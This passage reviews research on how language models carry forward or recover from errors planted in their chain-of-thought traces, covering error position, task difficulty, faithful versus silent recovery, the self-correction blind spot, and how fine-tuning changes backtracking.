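The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% when it came halfway and 22.5% when it came at three quarters. Silent recoveries rose by 16.7 percentage points between the early and late positions. This increase is much less reliable than the error rates, because another model judged whether each recovery was open or silent. The share of recoveries classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions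 of the judge's instructions.

An early error also has more steps after it. The model carried errors forward in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left, and in 41.0% with nine or more. Comparing only errors with the same number of steps left doesn't isolate the effect of position, because later errors then come from longer traces, which probably answer harder questions. With three steps left, an error a quarter of the way through belongs to a four-step trace, while an error three quarters of the way through belongs to a twelve-step trace. Among errors with three or four steps left, Jia and Mu found that the model carried those in the middle of the trace forward least often. They attribute the higher rate for late errors to hard BBH problems.

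A late error also follows more correct working. If the model has already written most of a sound argument for option C, a claim that the answer is B conflicts with more of the text than it would near the start. The lower rate for late errors could therefore be due more to the evidence in the trace than to the error's position.

### Easy and hard tasks

Difficulty mattered more than position. Gemma carried 3.9% of errors forward on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems, the rate was 64.5%. They conclude that models can ignore their traces on easy tasks but depend on them on hard ones. This fits the theory of copying and recomputing, since a model can recompute the answer from the question only if it can redo the missing work without writing it down.

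The BBH rate is probably too high. Two annotators checked 35 BBH continuations that the scoring program had marked as carrying the error forward, and found that 40% had silently repaired it and reached right answers that the program had missed. In a random sample, the annotators' rates were 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BBH, so the benchmarks rank in the same order but the gaps between them are smaller.

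On BBH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, carried errors forward in 16.8% of cases, compared with 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning them on traces from a larger model, so imitation of those traces is a more direct explanation. The altered steps came from the solution that follows the model's thinking, so if the thinking stayed in the context, the model could also have copied the right values from it.

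### A wrong first attempt

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied much longer traces. They count everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. In their benchmark, these first steps average 1,355 tokens, so each is closer to a whole first attempt than to a single equation.

Liao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempt competition problems 64 times each, then asked it for an answer based on the first step alone. When that answer was wrong, the full trace was 40 percentage points less likely to end in the right one. Hard problems make both answers more likely to be wrong, which explains part of the correlation. The gap remained when they grouped problems by difficulty, at 33 points for the easiest group and 43 for the hardest, but they used only three broad groups, so difficulty could still vary within each.

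In a more direct test, researchers took the model's own correct write-up of a solution and removed the sentences that stated the answer. In one version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then started a new trace with the write-up, followed by "Alternatively".

| Start of the trace | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct write-up | 94.8% | 71.4% |
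| Write-up with altered answer | 28.5% | 37.0% |

The gap overstates the harm because the correct write-up gives the model a nearly finished solution. The altered number is also the last result of a derivation, though that derivation comes first in the trace.

Liao and colleagues make a fairer comparison with their benchmark, LaBoR, which measures accuracy on 53 problems with and without a wrong first attempt. Most models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the wrong attempt, a difference of about two to six problems. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had the highest score at 47.2%, did no worse with it. Liao and colleagues had kept only first attempts from which two DeepSeek models failed to recover, so the benchmark over-represents mistakes that are hard to recover from. They never placed the same mistake later in a trace, so their results show that a mistake at the start can be harmful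 but not that it is worse than one in the middle.

### Where errors naturally fall

There is little evidence about where models make their first mistake when no one has inserted an error. While building LaBoR, Liao and colleagues collected 667 first attempts that a model had ended by writing "Alternatively". In 495 of them, the model could not give the right answer from that attempt alone. This suggests that small reasoning models often go wrong early on competition problems, but some of those attempts may have been unfinished rather than wrong.

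In *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that faults in unsatisfactory responses cluster near the end, so their training method penalises only the last part of those responses. But a fault that shows at the end may have begun much earlier.

Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong traces that GPT-4 wrote for school problems. GPT-4 made a calculation error and carried it forward in only seven of them, which is further evidence that wrong numbers inserted on purpose poorly represent the errors models make naturally.

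### Kinds of error

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared five changes to partial GSM8K solutions, using 100 problems for each. The table gives the average accuracy of 13 models.

| Change | Original solution | Altered solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Result converted to other units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
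| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Only the first row directly measures recovery from a wrong step. Converting 180 minutes to 10,800 seconds is correct, and some questions don't specify a unit for the answer. The false equation appears next to the true one. In the printed example of irrelevant additions, the solution already contains the final answer.

Small models lost the most accuracy after a wrong calculation. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and Llama 3.1 8B from 96% to 61%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. These are the newest models in any of the error-insertion tests described here, but stronger ones have since replaced them. School problems are also too easy to show how such models handle errors in problems they can barely solve.

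The 35-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B is much larger than the 12.4% of errors it carried forward on GSM8K in Jia and Mu's test. The difference may be due to the type of number altered. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the altered number is one given in the question, so the model can copy the correct value from there. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal altered the results of calculations, which the model has to recalculate.

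Their models may also have had an easier task. Gemini 3 Flash describes one error as a typo in "the partial solution", which suggests the wrong steps were in the user's message. Models correct errors in user messages more readily than in their own replies. Some of the errors are also glaring, such as 40 − 7 = 89.

### Open and silent recovery

In 2024, Yee and colleagues tested what makes faithful and unfaithful recoveries from errors more likely in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B. Annotators classed a recovery as faithful if the text showed how the model got back to the right value, and as unfaithful otherwise. The faithful class therefore includes traces that redo the calculation without mentioning the mistake.

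They increased a number in each trace by either 1 or 101. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

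All three models recovered more often from the large error. GPT-4's additional recoveries were faithful, while almost all of the other two models' were unfaithful. Jia and Mu found that error size made little difference, but their largest change doubled a number and added 3, which stands out less than adding 101 to a small number.

Yee and colleagues also varied the evidence for the right value, this time testing only GPT-4. They changed either a number copied from earlier text, a newly calculated number, or both a calculated number and its later repetition.

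| Altered number | GSM8K, faithful | GSM8K, unfaithful | SVAMP, faithful | SVAMP, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 58.1% | 36.9% | 67.6% | 30.2% |
| Calculated | 51.8% | 26.8% | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| Calculated and repeated | 12.8% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 40.9% |

Repeating the wrong value sharply reduced faithful recoveries on both GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school problems. Unfaithful recoveries fell on GSM8K but nearly doubled on SVAMP. SVAMP problems need fewer steps, so GPT-4 may have worked out the answer again without using the trace. If so, repeating an error in the trace can hide a model's reasoning as well as mislead the model.

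Models also recovered more often when given signs that the text was unreliable. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters before the error with random ones, Claude 3 Opus recovered in 98.6% of GSM8K cases, up from 69.6%, but almost all of these recoveries were unfaithful. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes raised its faithful recoveries from 3.2% to 15.9%.

Yee and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. They showed that the two kinds respond differently to the same change, but did not examine the models' internals. In Llama-3 70B, the larger error increased both kinds, so one does not always replace the other.

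### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it or fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, where the question is 1 + 1, the model corrects "The answer is 3" when the user has written it, but when the same words are in its own reply, it ends the reply without correcting them.

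Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The test problems range from trivial questions to GSM8K solutions with planted errors and competition solutions with errors that language models actually made.

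The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, or even a negative one, which means they did better after errors in their own replies.

Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure into the models' replies, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook their natural mistakes. In a separate test, Tsui presented mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's text. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known how to fix the rest.

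The two conditions also differ in that the model starts a new reply after a user's message but usually stops after a complete answer in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from that of who appears to have made the error. Appending "Wait" to the reply keeps the model from stopping, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking on. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not start doing so unprompted.

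Tsui also found that the internal states of Llama and Qwen models differ depending on whether an error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting a model's state towards the one it had after a user's error made the model correct more errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so it seems to trigger correction in another way.

### Correction words in training data

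To explain the blind spot, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But", "No" and "Hmm" in eight datasets used for training after pretraining.

| Dataset | Median per example | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five general instruction datasets | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 170 | 278 | 326 |

The last two datasets consist of traces from reasoning models. Tsui argues that models trained on few corrections rarely write any. The counts fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because they are per example and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. "But" and "No" also have many uses besides correction. A model trained on long traces could have a smaller blind spot because it writes longer responses, because it habitually checks its work, or because of the corrections in those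 traces.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, using the low-rank method LoRA.

| Test | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Accuracy after an error in the model's reply, once trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K solutions | 97.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% |
| Competition solutions | 88.9% | 21.2% | 23.2% |

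The average blind spot fell by 76% even though less than 2% of the training traces were about mathematics, so the model had evidently learned a general habit rather than new mathematics. A small blind spot means only that the model does about as well after its own errors as after a user's, and the model still failed most of the GSM8K and competition problems.

This experiment shows that training on such traces can cause models to recover from planted errors, which the word counts alone could not show. It does not fully separate the effect of the corrections from the effects of the traces' other features. Li and colleagues removed sentences with words like "wait" from their training data and found little change in ordinary accuracy. To test whether the corrections matter for recovery, researchers could train models on the same traces with and without those sentences, then compare how often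 the models recover from errors planted in their reasoning.

LoRA succeeded with Llama, which could already correct errors in a user's text. In the retry-data experiments, low-rank updates failed to teach correction to models that had trained only on error-free solutions. The results may differ because a small update is enough to bring out an ability that a model already has, but not to teach a new one.

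The same Qwen3 model has a blind spot with thinking off and little or none with thinking on, so training a model on corrections does not guarantee that it will make them in every format.

### Backtracking before and after training

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with outcome-reward reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on a larger model's correct solutions to the same physics problems. They then counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 8,000 traces each from the original model and the two trained copies.

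| Model | Corrections per trace | In correct attempts | In wrong attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 | 7,148 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 7,136 |
| After SFT | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8,361 |

SFT reduced backtracking in both correct and wrong attempts. Since the traces also became longer, corrections per thousand tokens halved, from 3.4 to 1.7. Backtracking may have fallen because Woodward and colleagues kept only solutions with right answers. In the original model, correct attempts contained far fewer corrections than wrong ones, so if the larger model behaves similarly, the filter would have removed many of the traces with the most backtracking.

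Reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking but shifted it towards successful attempts. Woodward and colleagues interpret this as more productive self-correction. Some of the shift could arise simply because attempts that would have failed before training now succeed. The averages imply that about 39% of attempts were correct before training and 54% afterwards. If the newly successful attempts had kept the average backtracking of failed ones, the average for correct attempts would have risen from 12.9 to about 18. The remaining rise to 20.6, and the fall in backtracking among wrong attempts, suggest that the model's behaviour changed too. However, correct attempts also became longer, and their corrections per thousand tokens rose only from 3.6 to 3.8.

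The drop after SFT can be reconciled with the results of Ren and colleagues, whose model used many more correction words after fine-tuning on long traces. Their model wrote almost none beforehand, while Woodward and colleagues started with one that already backtracked constantly. Both results would be expected if SFT pulls a model towards the habits in its training traces.

### Links to the training experiments

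Tsui's fine-tuning result is the closest link between trained models' behavior and their training data. Like *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, it shows that models can learn to correct planted errors, but it does not show whether Llama would also correct more of the errors it makes itself.

The results on position don't support each other as they appear to, because they concern different stages. Misra and colleagues found that a model learns less well from training data with early errors, whereas Jia and Mu's finding is about how an already trained model responds to text in its context.

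No experiment described here links the distribution of errors in training traces to the trained model's tendency to carry errors forward. Jia and Mu found that a model's response to wrong steps varies greatly with problem difficulty, which suggests that such an experiment should include both problems the model can solve without a trace and problems it cannot.
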